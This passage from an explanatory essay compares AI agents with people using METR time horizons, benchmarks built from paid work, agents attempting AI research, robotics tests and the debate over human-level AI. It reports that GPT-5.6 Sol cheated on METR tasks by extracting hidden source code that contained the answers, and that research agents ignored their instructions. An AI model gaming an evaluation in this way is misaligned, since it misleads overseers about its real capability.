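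METR then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for people, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The success rate follows a logistic curve when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With h at two hours and β at 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

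A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. Their chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

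### The longest horizons are the least certain

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it had. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends greatly on how METR treats those attempts.

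| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and an employer would presumably do the same, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

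Most of the tasks behind these horizons involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A single figure in hours therefore describes a model's software work much better than its work in general.

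### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate declines like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

T₅₀, the 50% horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating itself.

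The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is T₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to his model's prediction for such noisy data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were further from the prediction, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. For that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

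Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. An analysis by Hamilton (2026) had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. If two groups had the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

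If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio was 0.09, which would require a k of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, though he suspected that a single model's results were too noisy to explain.

The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A company that needs 99% reliability can't yet trust any of these curves.

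### What the curve can't show

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length couldn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, an agent that succeeded on 72% of one-hour tasks would succeed on only 4% of ten-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, but only because nearly all its successes on ten-hour tasks are on the easy ones.

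Opus 4.5's low ratio is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but the rate could still be constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task from the same mixture succeeds. If the first chance is higher, the risk of failure grows with task length. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence that the risk falls as tasks get longer for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, it appeared to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

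These results rest on assumptions that Zhao acknowledges the data can't verify, such as that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. A rising risk could mean that agents' errors build up, or that long tasks are harder than one would expect from how long they take humans. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

Some tasks may not be chains of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating a task's length as something like a chess rating, so a longer task is a stronger opponent. In the simplest version, P(success) is h / (h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Opus 4.5. This account suits work that takes a long time because it needs one difficult idea. Someone might spend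 a week on a mathematical proof with only four steps, and an agent that never makes careless mistakes could still fail to find it.

### Whose time counts as human time

METR rates a task as two hours long if the people it hires take two hours to complete it. These people average about five years of relevant experience but, like the agents, are new to the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors and says its times probably overestimate how long experts take on equivalent work in their own jobs. If someone who knows the project could finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon could complete half of the tasks that take that person about 30 minutes.

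METR also leaves failed attempts out of its average times. According to Ord, the human results plotted by Kwa and colleagues show success falling to about 50% on tasks of around 90 minutes, which would be these people's time horizon by the standard METR applies to machines. Some of them may have given up on tasks they could have finished, and the group mixed stronger and weaker workers. Still, the figures suggest that a model with a 16-hour horizon far outperforms an individual contractor on such tasks.

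The same number could therefore lead an employer to underestimate or overestimate a model. The model may beat someone hired for the day on a long, clearly specified programming task, yet take far longer to become useful than a colleague who already knows why the code was written that way.

### Tests that pass and code that nobody would use

METR's tasks have success criteria that a computer can check. To find out what these criteria miss, METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same work with automated tests and by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none were ready to merge into the project.

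All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a passing solution, roughly a third of the average time the developers had spent on the original tasks. Both scores are therefore misleading for someone deciding whether to use the agent. The agent didn't produce finished work, but a developer willing to finish it herself might still save time.

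METR (2026) ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems in which OpenAI found faulty checks. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. The models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than on the automatic tests, and the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

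The faulty tests that OpenAI found cause the opposite error by rejecting solutions that work. OpenAI says this happens partly because developers often write tests to check one particular change. METR found such tests for only 1 of the 27 problems it examined. OpenAI's rate was much higher, probably because it had chosen problems that models repeatedly failed.

METR doesn't claim that its newer results reveal a limit on what agents can do. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. But the comparison does show that a company can't assume an agent that scores 60% on a test will solve 60% of the company's programming problems without help.

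### Specified tasks and whole projects

Benchmarks based on paid work can give very different impressions depending on how much of the job they include. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. The model receives a request and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet, and other experts compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In 2025, the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality.

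*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead used whole freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. The agent has to deliver everything the client asked for, to a standard a reasonable client would accept. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did this for 2.5% of projects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither result describes what agents can do today, but the contrast between the two results from the same month is still informative.

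The length of the projects could explain much of the gap. If a project has ten independent parts that must all be acceptable, and an agent has a 70% chance of doing each one acceptably, it will deliver an acceptable project only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But the projects also involve different kinds of work, and an agent that writes good reports may be bad at animating even a short film. The two results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the length of the projects and how much from the kind of work.

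*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a newer benchmark produced for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more of the work involved in finding information. In its finance tasks, agents had to find what they needed among thousands of files, whereas GDPval requires a single document. Agents were tested in 11 fields with up to eight hours for each task, and the best model scored 12%. A Turkish press report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, identifies the best model as Claude Opus 5.5 and lists GPT-6 Astra third at 9.6%.

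A score of 12% isn't necessarily far below human level, because skilled people might also fail many of these tasks in eight hours. The results in law need particular caution. Every model scored zero, which could mean that current agents can't do the work, but a single flaw in the tasks or the scoring could also explain it. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, Astra ranks first.

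Companies' own records are valuable evidence because they cover real work rather than benchmark tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict. But these records include only the tasks that employees chose to hand over. If better models encourage employees to delegate harder work, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve.

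### Two research projects with the engineering done

The clearest recent example of the gap between doing the steps of a job and completing it comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

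The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met. In one project, the agent found that four rented machines kept crashing because a directory was missing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

A different kind of mistake ruined the papers. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring possible approaches but settled on one after 5. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak experiments, and spent the remaining days arguing that no approach of that kind could work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

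The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped considerably with those of the human experts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started over, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This failure is hard to explain by simply counting errors and repairs, because an agent can repair 99 mistakes out of 100 and still fail if the remaining one is its choice of what to spend the week on.

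The evidence is limited, since there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The comparison is also demanding, because the original authors had worked for months and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. But the low scores and specific criticisms make it unlikely that the reviewers' preferences explain the whole result.

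### Missing ability or missing access

Optimists about agents can reply that these tests often withhold what a human worker would have. An agent may lack the right software, not know the project's unwritten standards or not be allowed to contact the customer. If so, fixing this could close much of the gap without any improvement in the model. In GDPx, for example, a safety filter can stop a model from doing work it is able to do.

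The reply fits METR's review of SWE-bench solutions well, since the agents received no comments and had no chance to revise. It fits the 2025 study less well, because METR checked the 18 tasks and concluded that everything the agent needed was public. The agent could have looked at how the rest of the project handled documentation and tests.

Kirgis and colleagues tested part of the reply by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw many of the same failures. Sol found a better source of data, but it used up its model budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its preferred solution. A lack of money or time doesn't explain the two main results either, because those agents left much of their budget unused. They also ignored instructions about the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring, so more instructions of the same sort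 might not have helped.

A more systematic approach is to give agents the same project with different amounts of help, while keeping the data, goal and scoring fixed. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 scientific projects and 18 combinations of models and harnesses.

| What the agent receives | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full instructions for the method | 50.9 |
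| The method, without the procedure | 29.1 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.6 |
| The goal, the data and some irrelevant information | 27.0 |

Agents lost 22 points when they had to work out the procedure, but only another 2.5 when they also had to choose the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a known method into a working procedure. Agents averaged 51 even with full instructions, so they must lack something besides guidance.

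These scores don't show whether agents depend on guidance more than people do. A scientist would presumably also do worse if she had to work out the procedure herself. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same projects with the same levels of help. If people lost 5 points where agents lost 22, that would mean agents depend more on guidance than people do. If both lost about 20, the result would mostly show that instructions are useful.

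Researchers can test other explanations for a failure in the same way, one change at a time.

| Suspected obstacle | What to change | A result that points to missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the project | Provide past discussions, standards and examples | It has the information but doesn't apply it |
| The harness or tools are poor | Use the developer's own harness and the tools professionals use | It makes the same mistakes |
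| The agent lacks permission | Grant access in a safe copy of the real system | It fails at steps that it can now carry out |
| The agent gets no feedback | Return a reviewer's comments and allow revisions | Its revisions don't bring the work closer to acceptance |

Even if an AI succeeds after one of these changes, its original failure may still have been fair. If the reviewer's comments amount to a list of corrections, much of the skill is the reviewer's. Researchers can check this by giving the same comments to someone new to the project, or by measuring how much of the reviewer's time each accepted piece of work takes.

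Missing context is the hardest case, because obtaining it is often part of the job. The new employee's instructions didn't cover everything, so she asked someone. An agent that can't contact anyone lacks access, but one that could message the customer about an ambiguous request and guesses instead lacks an ability the job requires. A test can distinguish these cases only if the agent has someone to ask and the scoring accounts for whether it asks.

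## Perception and action in the physical world

An agent can write code or research papers entirely by typing, but the cook in the stranger's kitchen also has to lift a wet pan and drain the pasta without dropping the pan. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

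Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, like Brooks's argument for starting with simple creatures. Our ancestors had many millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

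### Evolution, data, hardware and mistakes

Evolution helps explain which skills people find easy, but it is a less reliable guide to which ones machines find hard. Recognising faces is far older than writing, yet computers became good at it years before they could write a decent essay. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra failed in all 11 of its attempts to insert an electrical plug with real robots, even though plugs are a recent invention. Counting plug insertion as ancient because it relies on old skills of the hand would make the evolutionary explanation fit almost any result, since nearly everything people do relies on some ancient skill.

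Scarce training data better explains the difference between faces and plugs. The internet has billions of photographs but few records of how a hand moves and what it feels as it inserts a plug. Robotics researchers usually have to create such records by steering a robot themselves. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the demonstrations for this year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, total about 1,950 hours. By comparison, a person would need about 670 million hours to read the ten trillion words that a language model might train on.

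The demonstrations also show only successes, notes the Robot Learning Collective, the team that won the 2025 competition, so a robot that drops a cup has never seen anyone pick one up off the floor. Training on recovery can help a great deal. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a real robot making coffee retried two steps with the paper filter after failing at them. It completed 94% and 82% of these retries with a component trained for recovery, and 14% and 8% without it.

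The explanations based on evolution and on scarce data can both be right, because evolution may have given people a head start that machines have to make up for with data.

Poor hardware is another suspect, and researchers can test it by letting a person operate the same robot. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, had three experts steer a simulated two-armed robot through virtual-reality controls, with the same time limits and success criteria as 30 control models. The experts had over 1,000 hours of practice each and had helped to build the benchmark's data set, so they represent very skilled operators and not average adults. The table adds later results for GPT-6 Astra from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

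| Who controls the simulated robot | Limit on steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Normal | 76% |
| Best of 30 control models, July 2026 | Normal | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after studying demonstrations | Normal | Roughly 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after studying demonstrations | Up to ten times normal | 82% |

The experts' success rate shows that the simulated body could do most of the tasks, so most of the gap in July came from how the models controlled it. The body or the remote controls probably mattered more in tasks that needed precision, where the experts succeeded only 64% of the time. Astra scored higher than the experts when it was allowed ten times as many steps, but they might also have done better with the longer limit.

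The last two rows also show how much the consequences of mistakes matter. A failed grasp wastes a few steps in a simulation, but on a real robot it can break a glass or the robot's own fingers. A model that succeeds by trying repeatedly therefore loses much of its advantage outside the simulator.

### From camera images to motor commands

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, which developers make by taking a model that already understands images and text and training it to produce movements. A widely used example is π0.5, released by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025. Models of this type work in a cycle:

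1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists take pictures. The model encodes them as numbers, together with an instruction such as "put the pan on the stove" and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. A smaller network, called the action expert, uses this information to propose a short series of movements. In BEHAVIOR, each movement consists of 23 numbers: three for the wheeled base, four for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.
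3. Ordinary control software turns these numbers into commands for the motors.
4. The robot carries out part of the series, takes new pictures and plans again. The model in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* proposes 50 movements, carries out at most 32 and replaces the rest.

The action expert starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. During training, the developers mix a movement from a demonstration with random noise:

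noisy movement = t × noise + (1 − t) × demonstrated movement

Here t is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the noise minus the demonstrated movement. Suppose the right angle for a joint is 10 degrees and the random starting value is 50. The difference is 40, so a well-trained network taking four equal steps subtracts 10 each time and arrives at 10 degrees. The random start is useful because there may be several good movements. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned their average would knock the cup over. With different random starting values, the network can produce a movement around either side.

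A single picture often doesn't show what to do next. A closed fridge looks the same before a cook takes out the milk and after she puts it back. The model built by He and colleagues therefore receives two earlier pictures, from one and two seconds before, and an estimate of how far the task has progressed. It is a world action model, meaning that it also predicts what the cameras will see next.

Such a model can be less general than its name suggests. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each of the competition's 100 tasks. This is sensible for a competition, but the model has no code for a task it wasn't trained on.

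A general-purpose language model can supply some of the missing flexibility by controlling the robot directly or by supervising a faster model. On RoboDojo at the normal limit, π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time and Astra alone 16%. When Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the success rate was 24% to 26%. It rose to 54% when Astra had also studied demonstrations, but this used over seven times as much text processing as Astra alone.

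### Delay, touch and spilled water

Games like those in *ARC-AGI-3* pause while the agent thinks and have an undo button, but an egg rolling across a counter at 10 centimetres a second travels a metre during ten seconds of thought. Larchenko and colleagues' own control model responds in about 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough to catch the egg. Astra is too slow to do so. On a real humanoid robot, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour. Most simulators hide this delay by pausing until the model answers.

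Many of these systems lack touch. The tools that Larchenko and colleagues gave Astra provided no data on contact or force, so it had to judge from pictures and finger positions whether it was holding something. In one RoboDojo task, Astra saw a mug's handle overlapping a peg and concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. A person would have felt that the peg wasn't taking the weight. When Astra controlled a real robot hand, it couldn't tell how hard the fingers were straining, and its repeated attempts to grasp an object heated them to 62 °C before it stopped.

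The company Galbot found a similar division in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra followed route instructions 92% of the time, but it struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers to move an object within the hand.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. In another simulated task, Astra knocked over a cup, stood it up again and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid was still on the table and the attempt failed. On a real robot, pressing the gripper against the table while folding a thin cloth triggered a safety shutdown, which usually ended the trial.

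### People and language models at the same controls

*RoboDojo* tests skill with objects, while *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models make sensible decisions in a real building. The robot had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, and ordinary software handled the driving. The model could take a photo, look at a map, choose a place to go, send a message or wait. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page. Six models had five attempts at each task.

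| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 100% | 40% | 43% |
| Notice that the customer has moved and ask where they are | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100% | 40% | 20% |
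| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 100% | 40% | 27% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% |

The hardware can't explain this gap, because people did well with the same robot. The interface can't easily explain it either. Sharrock and colleagues designed it to suit language models, and when the models succeeded, they finished faster than people. Many of the failures look like poor judgement. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later.

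Only three people took part, so the 67% for waiting means that one of them failed. The result for the missing customer is much clearer, since the models failed all 30 attempts and every person succeeded. The scoring was sometimes harsh. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, moved to get a better view, got lost and gave up, which counted the same as choosing the wrong bag. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

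### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests how well robots combine moving around, handling objects and keeping track of a long task, though only in simulation. Its 100 household tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entrants by a score that gives partial credit, so a robot that meets three of a task's four goals gets 0.75. The success rate counts only completed tasks.

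| Entry | Tasks | Partial-credit score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.26 | 12% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 0.68 | 48% |
| 2026 second place (He and colleagues) | 100 | 0.62 | 41% |

The improvement is not a result of easier tasks. He and colleagues completed 38% of the original 50 tasks in their own tests, despite a stricter time limit than in 2025.

Human performance serves mainly to set the time limit in this comparison. A robot gets one and a half times the average time people took when they steered the same robot, or nearly nine minutes for a typical task. Because the demonstrations include only successes, they don't show whether people would succeed more or less often than 48% of the time. They do show that a person steering the robot can complete every task. A person working by hand would presumably be much faster, so even a robot that matched the demonstrators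 could be slow at housework.

Larchenko and colleagues also let Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, choosing ones where their own model did badly and Astra had often done better in trials. Astra practised each task beforehand in a simulator it could reset. Its average partial-credit score was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for their model. The choice of tasks favoured Astra, but the result still suggests that general knowledge and a little practice can sometimes replace a large collection of demonstrations. A typical attempt took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

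### Staged demonstrations and independent tests

A company's video of a robot folding laundry shows that the robot did it at least once, but can exaggerate how often it succeeds. The system built by He et al. completed 41% of tasks in a normal evaluation, but 80% when they kept only the best result for each version of each task across all their past evaluations. Editing the failures out of a video selects results in the same way. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules ban entrants from submitting results chosen this way.

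The organisers also test the leading entries on hidden versions of the tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that its system, A²-MEAS, succeeded 45% of the time on the public versions. The official ranking, which He and colleagues reproduce, gives an entry with that name 32% on the hidden ones. The developers may have improved the system after entering it, so the difference isn't necessarily due to tuning on the public tasks. He and colleagues' own system had almost identical public and hidden results.

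Evidence from real homes is thinner. A²-MEAS's developers tested its basic control model themselves on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task. It succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 27% for π0.5. We can't infer much about unfamiliar homes from this test unless the developers kept those settings out of the training data. The tabletop tasks also leave out much of what the cook does, such as walking around and searching cupboards.

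*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra on eight real robots without training it for any of them, and a person judged each result. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, but only 9 of 23 at finding its way around and searching for things. People gave Astra written details such as the robots' joint limits and, for some tasks, where to grip the object.

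These tests also show why a robot's failures need sorting before anyone counts them against the model.

| What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 left before anyone could take the butter | Judgement |
| Astra missed objects by centimetres until its tools measured depth | The software between model and robot |
| Astra thought a mug was hanging on a peg | Missing touch, and failure to check |
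| A robot's torso overheated, ending both attempts to collect flowers | Hardware |

A convincing test of a household robot would let outsiders choose the homes and tasks and would count every attempt. A person would also operate the same robot in the same homes, to show how many of the failures were due to its hardware rather than its AI.

### Whether physical tasks belong in the comparison

Many definitions of human-level AI leave out physical skill. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the ten-ability score by Hendrycks and colleagues don't require it, though Microsoft's phrase "all tasks" seems to include it. The best argument for leaving it out is that a paralysed person can be fully intelligent. Hardly anyone believes that Stephen Hawking became less intelligent as his muscles weakened, but he would have if physical skill were part of intelligence.

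A common reply is that Hawking could still draw on his years of moving around normally. But a machine might instead learn from text and video that a pan handle shouldn't stick out over the edge of the stove, and researchers can test whether it knows this regardless of how it learned it.

A bigger weakness of the analogy with paralysis is that some paralysed people can still direct actions their own muscles can't perform. Hawking could still have told a helper to turn the pan handle inwards. In 2011 a paralysed woman used signals from a brain implant to steer a robot arm and drink coffee from a bottle. Paralysis is therefore a fair analogy for a machine with no body, but not for a robot that fails at a task people can do with the same controls, because that robot has a usable body and can't use it well.

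So decisions about the physical world seem to belong even in a purely cognitive comparison. It is less clear whether fine motor control does. Burnell and colleagues count movement among the outputs of one of their ten cognitive faculties, and a surgeon has to learn her skill with a needle, but she doesn't become less intelligent if she develops a tremor.

People who want to include physical tasks also point out that cooks, nurses, plumbers and parents use most of their skills on things they can touch. This is a good reason to include such tasks in any claim about work in general, though it doesn't settle what intelligence is. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" covers nursing and plumbing, while Google's "most cognitive tasks" doesn't necessarily include them.

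Including physical tasks in a test can change whether the same machine is judged to match human intelligence. For example, a machine might match the median adult on 95% of cognitive tasks but only 40% of physical ones.

| Share of physical tasks | Tasks on which it matches people | Matches people on most tasks? | On at least 90%? | On all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | 89.5% | Yes | No | No |
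| 25% | 81% | Yes | No | No |
| 50% | 67.5% | Yes | No | No |

If the machine must succeed at 90% of tasks, making one task in ten physical is enough to change its result from a pass to a fail. If it must succeed at "most tasks", it would still pass with four-fifths of them physical, even though it fails at most physical tasks. A hospital could reasonably ignore that weakness if it wants help with its letters, but not if it wants patients lifted out of bed.

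## Arguments over whether machines have reached human-level intelligence

Some researchers think that machines already match people if physical skill doesn't count. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does. The four work on philosophy, linguistics and machine learning at the University of California San Diego. Replies appeared within days, and the dispute resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

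### The argument in *Nature*

In outline, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People have general intelligence, although every individual makes mistakes and nobody can do every cognitive task.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, such as people, show how much is enough.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
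4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
5. Current language models show as much breadth and depth as we ask of a person.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Premise 2 sets a lower standard than many people expect. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, explains that a system doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, for example, but nobody considers humans less intelligent because they can't do that.

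The evidence for premise 5 comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any person achieves. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of people. They are right that we consider people intelligent without an olympiad medal. But a medal may be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because the test may not measure the same ability in both.

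Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an article in which Chen and colleagues answer several objections. They answer the objection that language models lack bodies by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. On agency, they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. They excuse models' false statements because people have false memories too.

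Some people who argue that machines have reached human-level intelligence say that learning speed doesn't matter, because a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good at chess as someone who took one year. This is a fair argument about chess skill. But if both masters had to learn an unfamiliar game in a few days, most people would expect the faster learner to do better, and many would call her more intelligent.

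Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous raised other objections. Daniel Story noticed that the article starts by informally defining its subject as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then calls it human-centred bias to insist on tasks that involve a body, even though its own definition is already human-centred. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require forming new goals when circumstances change, which an oracle never does. Another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually identify the limits of her knowledge, so her mistakes are easier to plan around than a model's.

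The conclusion is also weaker than the title. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but couldn't do the new employee's job. Even if every premise is true, it follows only that language models belong in the same broad category as people, not that they match the median adult, or any other comparison class, on a stated range of tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

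### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier is a Turing test run at the same university. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If the two were impossible to tell apart, interrogators would pick the machine half the time.

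| Machine | Told to adopt a persona? | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (a simple 1960s chatbot) | No | 23% |
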